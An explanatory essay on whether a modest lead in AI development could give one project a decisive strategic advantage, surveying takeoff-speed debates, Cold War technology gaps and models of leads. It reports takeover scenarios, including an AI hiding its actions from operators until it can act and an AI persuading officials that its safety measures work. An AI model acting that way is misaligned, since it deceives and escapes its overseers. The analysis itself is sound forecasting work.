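# Decisive strategic advantage from a modest lead in AI development, and whether it requires markets to fail

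## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A decisive strategic advantage is a set of technological and other advantages large enough to let whoever holds it take control of the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in discussions of artificial intelligence with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that think far better than people do. A laboratory could gain such an advantage through an enormous lead, by building something so far beyond what its rivals have that they never get the chance to respond. It is more disputed whether a lead of a few months or years, which technology companies often have over one another, would be enough.

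Three people have shaped that dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on making AI systems safe, expects progress to accelerate steadily, with many projects competing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that one project could become dominant even if progress accelerates as Christiano expects.

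The argument that a modest lead could be enough has four steps:

1. One AI project gets modestly ahead of the next one.
2. It is still ahead when AI begins to change the world very quickly.
3. It turns its better AI into power over other people, by persuasion, by force or by trade.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can change the outcome, and it may come well before anything that looks like a takeover. For instance, a government that lets one company's software run its army may give up its last chance to object on the day it signs the contract.

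### Having the advantage and using it

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as superiority, in technology and otherwise, great enough for the holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition covers only the ability, so a project can have the advantage without using it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that a single project or a single AI would get this ability at 30 per cent or more, yet he did not expect a human group to take over the world. He thought an unaligned AI in the leading project, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might take over instead. Or a project with a well-aligned AI might decline to rule anyone and instead help the United Nations, for example, to enforce a ban on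 unauthorised attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly any mental work that a person can.

How much superiority a group needs depends on who its rivals are. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let a group conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy. A group with a deadly enough pathogen could threaten everyone alive without being able to govern a single city. To dominate the world, it might also have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

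The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be a company, a state, or an AI system acting for itself. Kokotajlo imagined leading AI firms that "go quiet" and live on investors' money while they hoard their results. A state could nationalise such a firm or run its own project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage by speeding up every branch of science and technology, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest of his long essay. The three candidates start from different positions because a state already has an army, a company is subject to a state's laws, and an AI system would first have to escape the control of the people who run it.

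Kokotajlo counted a successful coalition of AI developers as a project, but he was uneasy about applying the term to something as broad as the world economy, which no small group controls.

### Measuring a lead

The leader is the project that is ahead, and the follower is the next one behind it. The clock-time lead is the calendar time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is the distance between the two at one moment, measured in years of progress at the normal rate, before any speedup from AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures sudden jumps in a technology similarly, by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement.

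At the normal rate of progress, a follower six months behind in time is also six months behind in capability. If the whole field moves at ten times that rate, a follower still six months behind on the calendar has five years of ordinary progress to make up. Much of the disagreement about modest leads is about whether the lead in time or the lead in capability stays fixed when the pace changes.

The source of progress also matters. A project can keep the progress it makes private, while shared progress reaches all projects alike, for example through publication. Kokotajlo sketched a simple model in which each project can use everything public plus its own secrets. In the model, the project with the most secrets leads, even if its rivals together invent more.

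### Takeoff and its speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. The usual reason for expecting one is a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with Codex, an early OpenAI tool that helps programmers write code. Codex might do 1 per cent of the work of creating a new AI, and later systems might do 2, 5 or 50 per cent. An AGI could by definition do all of it, and could work faster than people and run as millions of copies.

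People measure the speed of this process in at least three ways. Bostrom used the time it takes to get from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

Christiano measured takeoff by economic growth instead. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed at length in writing, he predicted a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. World output now grows by a little under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 per cent. The test is therefore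 whether the world spends about four years growing much faster than it does today before growth becomes explosive.

A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how close a slow takeoff may be to counting as a fast one. In its example, AI is a plain substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI was producing almost nothing and the total was about one unit. With some ordinary human growth added, output has therefore just doubled over those four years, before the one-year doubling starts. If AI output grew a bit faster than threefold a year, it would not have. The commenter raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff on this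 test from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50.

"Slow" is therefore a misleading word for what Christiano had in mind. He thought the gradual path meant more upheaval, sooner, because weaker AI would have transformed the world before the strongest AI arrived. Yudkowsky objected to this framing because gradualists usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. He also doubted that economic output was the right thing to measure. He argued that regulators and bureaucracies would keep early AI from doing much for the economy, so growth might stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone.

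Christiano remarked that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo adopted this comparison and called such a world a "soft takeoff". Changes that took thirty years in the nineteenth century would take between four months and three years, approximately.

Bostrom's and Christiano's labels for takeoff speed differ. A two-year passage from human-level AI to superintelligence is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it would probably count as fast on Christiano's test unless weaker AI had already pushed the economy through a four-year doubling. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal research notes, proposes separating the shape of progress before takeoff from the speed of takeoff itself. This seems right for the question of leads, because in a very quick takeoff the follower has the means to fight back if the world is already full of nearly-as-good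 AI, but not if the world is like that of 2018.

### Efficient prices and efficient investment

People often object that market competition would prevent anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI, but this objection mixes up two different ideas. The argument is that if AI could give someone control of the world, investors would have noticed and funded competitors until nobody had much of a lead.

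One of these ideas is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information. *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, describes it as the view that financial markets are often highly effective at pooling what people know. Economists distinguish three forms of the hypothesis, which differ in the information that prices are supposed to reflect. To illustrate them, suppose researchers at a publicly traded company have secretly found a way to train a leading AI model for a tenth of the usual cost.

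- In the weak form, the share price reflects the history of past prices. Nobody can beat the market by studying the chart, but the price need not contain the secret.
- In the semi-strong form, the price reflects all public information. It stays where it is while the secret holds and jumps as soon as the company announces the result. An employee who bought shares the week before would make a profit, very likely an illegal one.
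- In the strong form, the price reflects private information too. The employee gains nothing, because the shares already cost what they are worth with the discovery included.

A secret lead is compatible with all three forms of market efficiency. In the semi-strong form, prices reflect only public information, so they need not reflect the lead. Even in the strong form, rivals could learn from a correct share price at most that the company is worth more than they thought, not what its method is.

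The real obstacle to the leader would be investment efficiency, meaning that somebody is already funding every research path known to be profitable. Prices can be right while this condition fails. Investors might value our company perfectly after its announcement while its competitors still lacked the staff, computers or conviction to follow it. The condition also covers only what people know, so if only one laboratory has seen that a path will be profitable, the others can neglect that path without violating the condition.

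Much of the takeoff debate is about investment efficiency. Yudkowsky tried to restate Christiano's view as ruling out that anybody invests a billion dollars in an unusual part of the field before anybody else has invested a hundred million. Christiano accepted this as a prediction, provided it was stated precisely enough. He thought that anyone who could raise the money for a world-conquering AI would have been beaten to the profits by someone who spent half as much six months earlier.

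### How the debate developed

The dispute goes back to a series of blog posts in late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom", as the foreword to their collected debate describes the question. Scott Alexander sums up the two positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing many things over decades and each invention leading to others. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years.

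Yudkowsky, in that argument, and then Bostrom, in his book, described a single AI, built by one project, that improves itself until nobody can resist it. Critics replied, in line with Hanson's views, that sudden jumps in technology are rare, that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, and that the others would band together against any project that did pull ahead. AI Impacts, a research group, largely agrees that such jumps are rare, though it calls the question open.

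Sotala argued in 2016 that a sudden takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but not necessary. The advantage depends on whether some offensive capability of the AI can overcome humanity's defences. A fairly small edge in a crucial field such as biological warfare might be enough, provided the AI could keep itself running afterwards. An AI could therefore gain a decisive advantage without overwhelming intelligence.

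Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* revived the gradualist case in 2018 with new arguments, though Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A year later, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument and claimed in a post that one project might win anyway. He partly took this back in January 2021. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* called one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed" because he had assumed that a lead would keep its length in calendar time while progress sped up, and he recommended leaving the post out of a retrospective selection of writing from 2019. The review also restates the original argument in an improved form and gives his revised overall view.

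Christiano and Yudkowsky argued the matter directly in September 2021. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a later attempt to distil these discussions, the participants tended to talk past each other and had trouble finding predictions that would test their views. Near the end of the exchange, Christiano said one reason was that Yudkowsky thought a project might come out of nowhere with a model able to end the world, but did not expect one to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money.

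## How long a lead must be, and how takeoff speed changes it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares how long takeoff lasts with how far apart rival projects usually are. If takeoff lasts a few days, a project that is months ahead will finish it before the follower begins, but if takeoff lasts for decades, the two will go through it at almost the same time.

To estimate the usual gap, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union for technologies that both thought important for military or symbolic reasons.

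| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
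| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The gap for the fusion bomb is longer than the dates suggest, apparently because Bostrom counted up to the first Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955 rather than the simpler device of 1953. He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Three of the six gaps were four months or less and the other three were at least three years, so no single length is typical. The United States and the Soviet Union also spent heavily and spied on each other. Countries with fewer resources took longer. France, for example, tested its first fission bomb 15 years after the United States.

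AI is mostly software, so mathematical ideas, which need no new factories, may be a closer comparison. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. A secret lead can therefore last several years even when the secret would fit on a few sheets of paper. Bostrom thought that surveillance and globalisation might shorten the usual gaps, but only to a point. A rival who can see everything the leader does may still need many months to switch to the leader's method.

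Bostrom compared these gaps with the length of takeoff and concluded that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time and very likely to go through a slow one together. If takeoff lasts months or years, the two projects' takeoffs might or might not overlap.

### Why the last stretch matters most

Two projects can go through takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, one a little behind the other. The gap widens when the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

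In Bostrom's example, takeoff takes one year and the leader is six months ahead. In the first nine months, an AI goes from human level to the crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself. In the last three months, it reaches strong superintelligence, which is far beyond the combined intelligence of humanity. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. He thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

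With a lead of two months, when the leader finished, the follower would already be a month past the crossover and two months from the finish. In this example, the leader finishes before the follower reaches the crossover only if its lead is longer than the final stretch of three months, regardless of how long the whole takeoff lasts.

Bostrom also gives a simple model of why the final stretch could be so steep. An AI's capability, *I*, grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort, *c*, and the difficulty is inversely proportional to capability, so d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Capability therefore grows exponentially, and Bostrom assumes it doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the AI adds its own effort, equal to *I*, so d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling then takes only 7.5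 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

Suppose two projects follow this path one month apart. Before the crossover, the leader is about 4 per cent more capable than the follower. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the follower has reached about 25 times that level. The leader is then 40 times as capable as the follower, although it is still one month ahead.

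This result assumes that improving the AI keeps getting easier. If the difficulty stays constant after the crossover and the AI does all the work, growth is exponential, and a one-month lead gives the same percentage advantage at the end as at the beginning. Bostrom meant both versions as illustrations, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

It is also unclear how large an advantage has to be. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. One estimate was that the team would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability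 could give a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant thought this threshold was too high, since a project might need to overpower only the world's armed forces and not its whole economy.

The leader's starting size matters a great deal. A 40-fold advantage would do little for the billion-dollar team, but a state that already produces a tenth of the world's output would need only a ninefold gain to match the rest of the world.

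### Kokotajlo's scaling conjecture

Kokotajlo tried to infer the necessary lead from history. He started from Christiano's picture of takeoff as an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, and progress during takeoff is *k* times faster, the leader needs 30/*k* years. This is three years if *k* is 10 and about 16 weeks if *k* is 100.

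In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he calls this a plausible conjecture because a 30-year lead in technology probably would not have enabled anyone to take over the world for much of human history, but probably would have during and after the Industrial Revolution. He kept this part of his argument when he withdrew the part about how leads last.

To compare the strength of countries at different times, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. This means that if Germany had travelled back from 1939 to 1910, it would probably have won a war against everybody. He claimed that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country had this much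 of an advantage over the world of 30 years earlier.

His supporting examples are mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. He used "obsolete" to mean roughly that one new ship could defeat a whole fleet of old ones. Aircraft fighting others built 30 years earlier would be limited only by their ammunition. He also thought that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way.

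The warship example suggests that a ten-year lead in a single important field may be enough. The same formula would then give a required lead of one year when *k* is 10 and about five weeks when *k* is 100. But superiority at sea falls far short of control of the world, so these figures are probably lower limits.

A commenter on the post objected that Germany's supply chains would not have travelled back in time with it. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade, including with the Soviet Union, and had too little fuel and munitions in reserve to finish its conquests. Kokotajlo replied that it would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the industry there. Failing that, it could have reorganised its own economy within a year or two and conquered the world afterwards. The commenter answered that the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel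 of the right quality, so the tanks would have run out of petrol. The commenter added that armies had once lived off the land and used captured weapons, but that equipment had become too specialised for this by the First World War. Kokotajlo conceded that the commenter might be right and called himself an armchair general.

The objection seems strong, and it applies to AI in a slightly different form. A leading AI company buys its chips, electricity and machinery from the people it would be trying to dominate. Unless it could seize or quickly replace these supplies, it might lose much of its advantage as soon as it used that advantage against them.

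The same commenter pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet-Afghan War, which ended in 1989, and the commenter treated this as close to a 30-year gap. That estimate is high, because the last of those weapons had arrived only about 12 years before the invasion, though many were of much older design. The United States overthrew the Taliban government within a few months but lost the political struggle over the next two decades. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but was unsure what it implied for AI.

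The war in Afghanistan shows that the lead needed to defeat an army may be much shorter than the lead needed to control a country. The United States used only a small part of its strength there, so a more ruthless or committed invader might have done better. Still, nearly all of Kokotajlo's examples are about winning battles, and a decisive strategic advantage requires the ability to dominate the world afterwards.

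Another weakness of the conjecture is that it relies on two observations, one from before the Industrial Revolution and one from after it. They suggest that the necessary lead became shorter, but they cannot show that it shrinks in exact proportion to the pace of progress. When a reader suggested that the advantage should depend on how many ideas ahead the leader is, Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. He said it would be good confirmation if data showed the necessary number of years falling in step with the rise in new ideas per year, but he did not have such data.

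Proportional scaling also assumes that everything else speeds up along with research. If research goes 100 times faster but a weapons factory still takes a year to build, a 16-week lead will run out long before the factory opens. But governments may not speed up either. If they need a year to notice the danger and agree on a response, the leader has more time than the formula implies.

Christiano accepted much of the reasoning for countries, but not for companies. He told Kokotajlo that a major power might well pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. Here, they disagreed more about who could gain the necessary lead than about how long it would have to be.

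### Whether AI will cross a threshold

If AI develops through a sudden jump, a lead of days could be enough. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether to expect such a jump, and Yudkowsky's main illustration was a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. When an atom in the pile splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if the factor is 0.999 but keeps growing if it is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has fallen about 22,000-fold in the first pile and risen about 22,000-fold in the second, even though the piles are almost identical.

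Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to behave similarly. He grants that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but perhaps only a month before, or even an hour. A follower a week behind might then have nearly the same technology and still be helpless against the leader.

His evidence from nature is that chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, but only humans have developed anything like a space programme. He also described a threshold at which a small improvement in an AI's abilities would greatly change its behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would wait, because they would still catch it, but one that could hide everything might act at once.

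Christiano replied that people would already have built and used a slightly worse system. If one AI could take off in a day, he argued, another that could take off in a month would have existed years earlier and would already have done so. He also argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If it overtook them only once it was thousands of times faster, it would have to have failed to do so when it was twice as fast. He therefore expected AI to take about a year to double its impact at the point when it overtakes them, rather than weeks. He thought evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness in the way that AI developers try to make their systems useful.

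Gradual progress would not necessarily keep the follower close. Christiano imagined doubling times that fall from 12 months to six and then to three. If the doubling times keep halving, the leader completes its fifth doubling after just over 23 months, when a follower six months behind has not quite completed its second. The leader is then more than eight times as capable, even though neither crossed a threshold.

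One reader of the exchange observed that a smooth process can produce an abrupt change, as when steadily heated water begins to boil. Christiano agreed and said he usually thought in terms of such models. So the disagreement is mainly about how long AI will stay in the range where it is useful but not overwhelming, and what it will be able to do there. Steam engines fit Christiano's view, since early ones were inefficient pumps and took many decades of improvement before they could pull trains. Atomic bombs fit Yudkowsky's better, since even the first ones, though crude by later standards, could each destroy a city.

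Christiano predicted in 2021 that programmers would get poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and that these would greatly speed up programming before any takeover. Coding assistants have since improved over several years and become widely used, which supports his view of the period before the crossover. This progress is much weaker evidence about the crossover itself, because Yudkowsky can say that AI has not reached his threshold yet.

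Christiano would also expect a more sudden takeoff in some circumstances. If people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds, he thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely. He would also move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped to a trillion dollars in one year after totaling only 100 billion until then. In both cases, an AI system might have a large effect without a slightly worse system having had a slightly smaller one first.

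### Estimates of how long takeoff will last

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used an economic model to estimate the length of takeoff. Unlike Bostrom, he focused on the period before human-level AI, when AI is still worse than people overall but already has enormous effects. He measured takeoff from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

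The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do a fifth of them. Rising investment, better chips and better software help close this gap, and AI speeds up the work on chips and software as it improves. Davidson estimated that closing the gap would take about three years. He thought AI would then need one to 12 months to become far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks.

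These times are so short because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In one worked example, 20,000 good researchers now need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 years of individual work. Improvements get harder to find, so by the time AGI exists, a doubling might require 100 times as much work, or four million years. But a developer that used a tenth of its training computers to run the finished AI could have 100 million copies working at once. Divided among them, the work for the next doubling would take about two weeks, though the example allows a month.

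The answer changes if the copies get in each other's way or have to wait for the same long training run to finish or a new chip factory to open. Davidson represented such delays with standard economic parameters for how well one input can replace another and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. Progress still accelerates sharply in most versions of the model, but not in one with more conservative assumptions. The three-year figure describes what AI could do if people set it up for each job, and it leaves out some delays that law and regulation might cause.

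Some of the model's dates now look wrong. Davidson guessed that investors would fully recognize AI's potential around 2034, but spending surged much earlier. His estimate of how long takeoff lasts depends less on that date than on the 10,000-fold gap and the bottlenecks, which are still uncertain.

If Davidson is right that AI will take one to 12 months to go from human level to superintelligence, a lead of three to five years, as in half of the Cold War races Bostrom compares, would be more than enough for the leader to become superintelligent before the follower reached human level. The leads of one to four months in Bostrom's comparison would be enough only if the transition took a time at the short end of Davidson's range.

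Researchers have more recently considered whether AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. If this took three to five years, progress would be 20 to 33 times faster than normal, and the necessary lead under Kokotajlo's formula would be about 11 to 18 months. This estimate is rough because he measured *k* against the Industrial Revolution, and a century of progress at today's pace may be considerably more than a century of progress at the pace of that time.

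### Economic growth and the point of no return

These estimates leave open when the leader has to be ahead. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the important moment is the point of no return, and that it may come years before AI visibly affects world output. He therefore rejects Christiano's test for takeoff speed, which is based on how quickly world output doubles.

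His main argument is that economic growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI, with no particular reason to arrive together. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Companies also have to design new products, build factories and compete with established businesses. But an AI that advises a political faction can be worth using even if it costs a million dollars a day. Countries in a new cold war might also keep their best AI secret, so that it barely affects the economy.

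Kokotajlo thinks that an AI may not need to take over a government to make its victory certain. It might only have to convince the people in charge that its safety measures work and that its critics are paranoid. After that, the passage of time would favor the AI.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. He thinks it was already very hard by then for anyone else to change which societies would dominate the world. Yet world output was still growing at about its old rate. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth became much faster only around 1850. He admits the comparison with AI is far from perfect.

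He proposes to judge the speed of takeoff by conditions in the period leading up to the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that:

- smaller failures give people a warning first;
- the most important AI systems differ from one another;
- many people are worried about the risk;
- many projects share in the progress;
- the world has already become strange and is changing fast.

Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show that his definition and Christiano's can give opposite answers. In the first, the whole world is alarmed about AI and many projects are competing, but new products take years to spread, and growth jumps from 3 to 300 per cent a year only after the point of no return. This is a slow takeoff by Kokotajlo's definition and a fast one by Christiano's. In the second, a government and a company suddenly build an AGI that costs 10,000 dollars for each hour of thought. The AGI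 quickly neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Kokotajlo's.

People could disagree for years about whether the conditions in Kokotajlo's definition had been met, whereas statisticians publish GDP figures regularly. Economic size can also set an upper limit on the advantage needed. A commenter on his review suggested that an AI with resources equal to more than half of world output could probably win by direct military force, without any special talent for persuasion or trickery. Kokotajlo agreed that better measures were needed. He suggested listing the skills that could bring about a point of no return and finding a way to measure each one.

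An early point of no return also makes his own scaling conjecture harder to apply. Under the formula, a short lead is enough only when *k* is large, meaning that technology in general is advancing very fast. If AI research has accelerated but factories, weapons and the rest of the economy have not, *k* may still be close to 1 in most of the fields that matter for winning a war. The leader would then need about the full 30 years in those fields. A project only months ahead would have to rely on a narrower advantage, in a skill that AI had already improved and that the project could use before the rest of the economy caught up.

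## Whether a lead lasts when progress speeds up

A project that is a year ahead today can use its lead to dominate others only if it is still ahead when AI is changing the world fastest. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that such a lead would tend to grow before then. He later noticed that he had conflated two measures of the lead, and that it would probably shrink on one of them.

### Hoarded and public ideas

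Kokotajlo used his model of public and secret ideas to answer the objection that no project could out-invent the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project either publishes its discoveries or hoards them. The project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, so it makes discoveries slightly faster than its nearest rival and pulls further ahead.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has 100 secret ones and the follower has 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the follower 1,010, so the leader is 90 ideas ahead. Now suppose that each project adds 10 per cent a year to the ideas it can use, and that both keep their new ideas secret. A year later, the leader can use 1,210 ideas and the follower 1,111, so the leader is 99 ideas ahead.

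In calendar time, however, the lead has not changed. At the start, the follower needed almost 11 months to get from 1,010 ideas to 1,100. A year later, it needs almost 11 months to get from 1,111 to 1,210. Kokotajlo had treated a growing lead in ideas as a lasting lead in time, and his argument about the leader's power depended on time.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two AI projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

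These cars move entirely under their own power, but a real project would get many of its ideas from elsewhere. Kokotajlo supposes that 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and 90 per cent from public discoveries. Most of the acceleration then acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them grows only slightly, and both are going much faster, so the second car covers that distance in much less time. He concludes that if the leader makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

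He admitted he was still confused, because his reading of history suggested the opposite. Rapid takeovers have happened many times, and he thinks power has become more concentrated over the centuries.

### Private and shared acceleration

A short calculation gives the same result as the car example. Let *x* be a project's capability, in years of progress at the normal rate. If a project's speed depends only on its own capability, then d*x*/d*t* = *p*(*x*), where *p* is the same function for both projects. The calendar date does not appear in this equation, so a follower that reaches a given capability six months after the leader will stay six months behind. More generally, if the leader's capability at time *t* is *f*(*t*) and the follower is *τ* years behind, the follower's capability is *f*(*t* − *τ*). The capability gap is the progress the leader has made in the last *τ* years, so it grows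 as the leader speeds up.

If all the acceleration is shared, both projects move at the same speed on any given date, d*x*/d*t* = *s*(*t*), and the capability gap between them, *g*, stays constant. At a steady speed *s*, the follower needs *g*/*s* years to reach the leader's current capability, so doubling the speed halves the lead in clock time.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and progress can speed up tenfold. Suppose first that the speed-up is private, so each project gets it only when it reaches a certain capability. The leader gets there first and starts to move at ten times the normal rate. The follower needs another six months at the normal rate to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes five years of normal progress. From then on, both move at the faster rate and stay five years of normal progress apart, which is still six months on the calendar.

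If both projects speed up tenfold on the same day, the gap between them stays at half a year of normal progress, but the follower can now cover it in about 18 days.

Most real cases would fall between these two. In the table below, a share of each project's speed comes from its own research and the rest from progress available to everyone. The shared progress becomes ten times faster for both projects at once, but the follower's own research speeds up only when the follower reaches the capability at which the leader's research sped up.

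| Private share of progress | Clock-time lead after the speed-up | Capability gap after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 days | 6 months |
| 10 per cent | 20 days | 6.6 months |
| 30 per cent | 25 days | 8 months |
| 50 per cent | 33 days | 11 months |
| 90 per cent | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| All | 6 months | 5 years |

With Kokotajlo's figure of 10 per cent private progress, the gap grows slightly but the lead in clock time collapses, as he described. The lead also falls to about a month if half of all progress is private. Most of it remains only if almost all progress is private.

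Even fully private progress does not guarantee a growing gap. If the easy discoveries come first and later ones take much more work, *p* may fall as capability rises. The capability gap then shrinks, although the follower stays just as far behind in time.

### Whether the lead would be enough

Kokotajlo conjectures that the leader needs to be 30/*k* years ahead when progress is *k* times faster. A six-month lead would then become decisive at *k* = 60 if all progress is private. If all progress is shared, acceleration would not help the leader, because the necessary lead and the actual lead both shrink in proportion to the speed. The leader would need to be 30 years ahead before takeoff began.

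The conjecture requires the same capability gap at every speed of progress. When progress is *k* times faster, a lead of 30/*k* years equals 30 years of progress at the normal speed. It therefore makes little difference whether a decisive advantage depends on ideas or on calendar time, as long as the follower is also moving at the faster speed.

In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo guessed that a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. On the assumptions behind the table, a 30 per cent private share is far too small, because the leader would have to start about 21 years ahead. The follower gets the other 70 per cent without having to do that research itself, and its own research speeds up just as much as the leader's once it reaches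 the same level.

His guess looks much better if the follower can never match the leader's own research. Suppose the leader can use every discovery, while the follower can use only the 70 per cent that the leader does not keep secret. The follower then progresses at 70 per cent of the leader's speed, and each year of takeoff adds about five months to the clock-time lead. If progress is 100 times faster than normal, the lead becomes long enough after about eight months. If progress is only ten times faster, the lead takes seven years to become long enough, which is probably longer than the takeoff would last.

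The lead grows more slowly when there is a strong second project. If the follower does 20 per cent of the research and keeps it secret too, the leader can use 80 per cent of all discoveries and the follower 70 per cent. The lead then grows by only about seven weeks a year. At 100 times the normal speed, the leader would need about two years to get far enough ahead. So it is hard to judge a company's prospects from its share of the world's research without also knowing its closest rival's share.

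### Leaks, copying and rediscovery

Secrets usually leak, but a leak does less to reduce a lead when progress is fast. If the follower learns each of the leader's secrets exactly a year late, it is never more than a year behind. But when research moves at ten times the normal pace, the leader makes ten years of normal progress in that year. To keep the capability gap from growing, leaks would have to speed up as much as research.

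Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to be only a bit more frequent than now, even if AI progress speeds up, because companies and governments would still consist of people using more or less the same internet. He is not very confident about this, since AI could help either the spies or the people trying to stop them. His main example is the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

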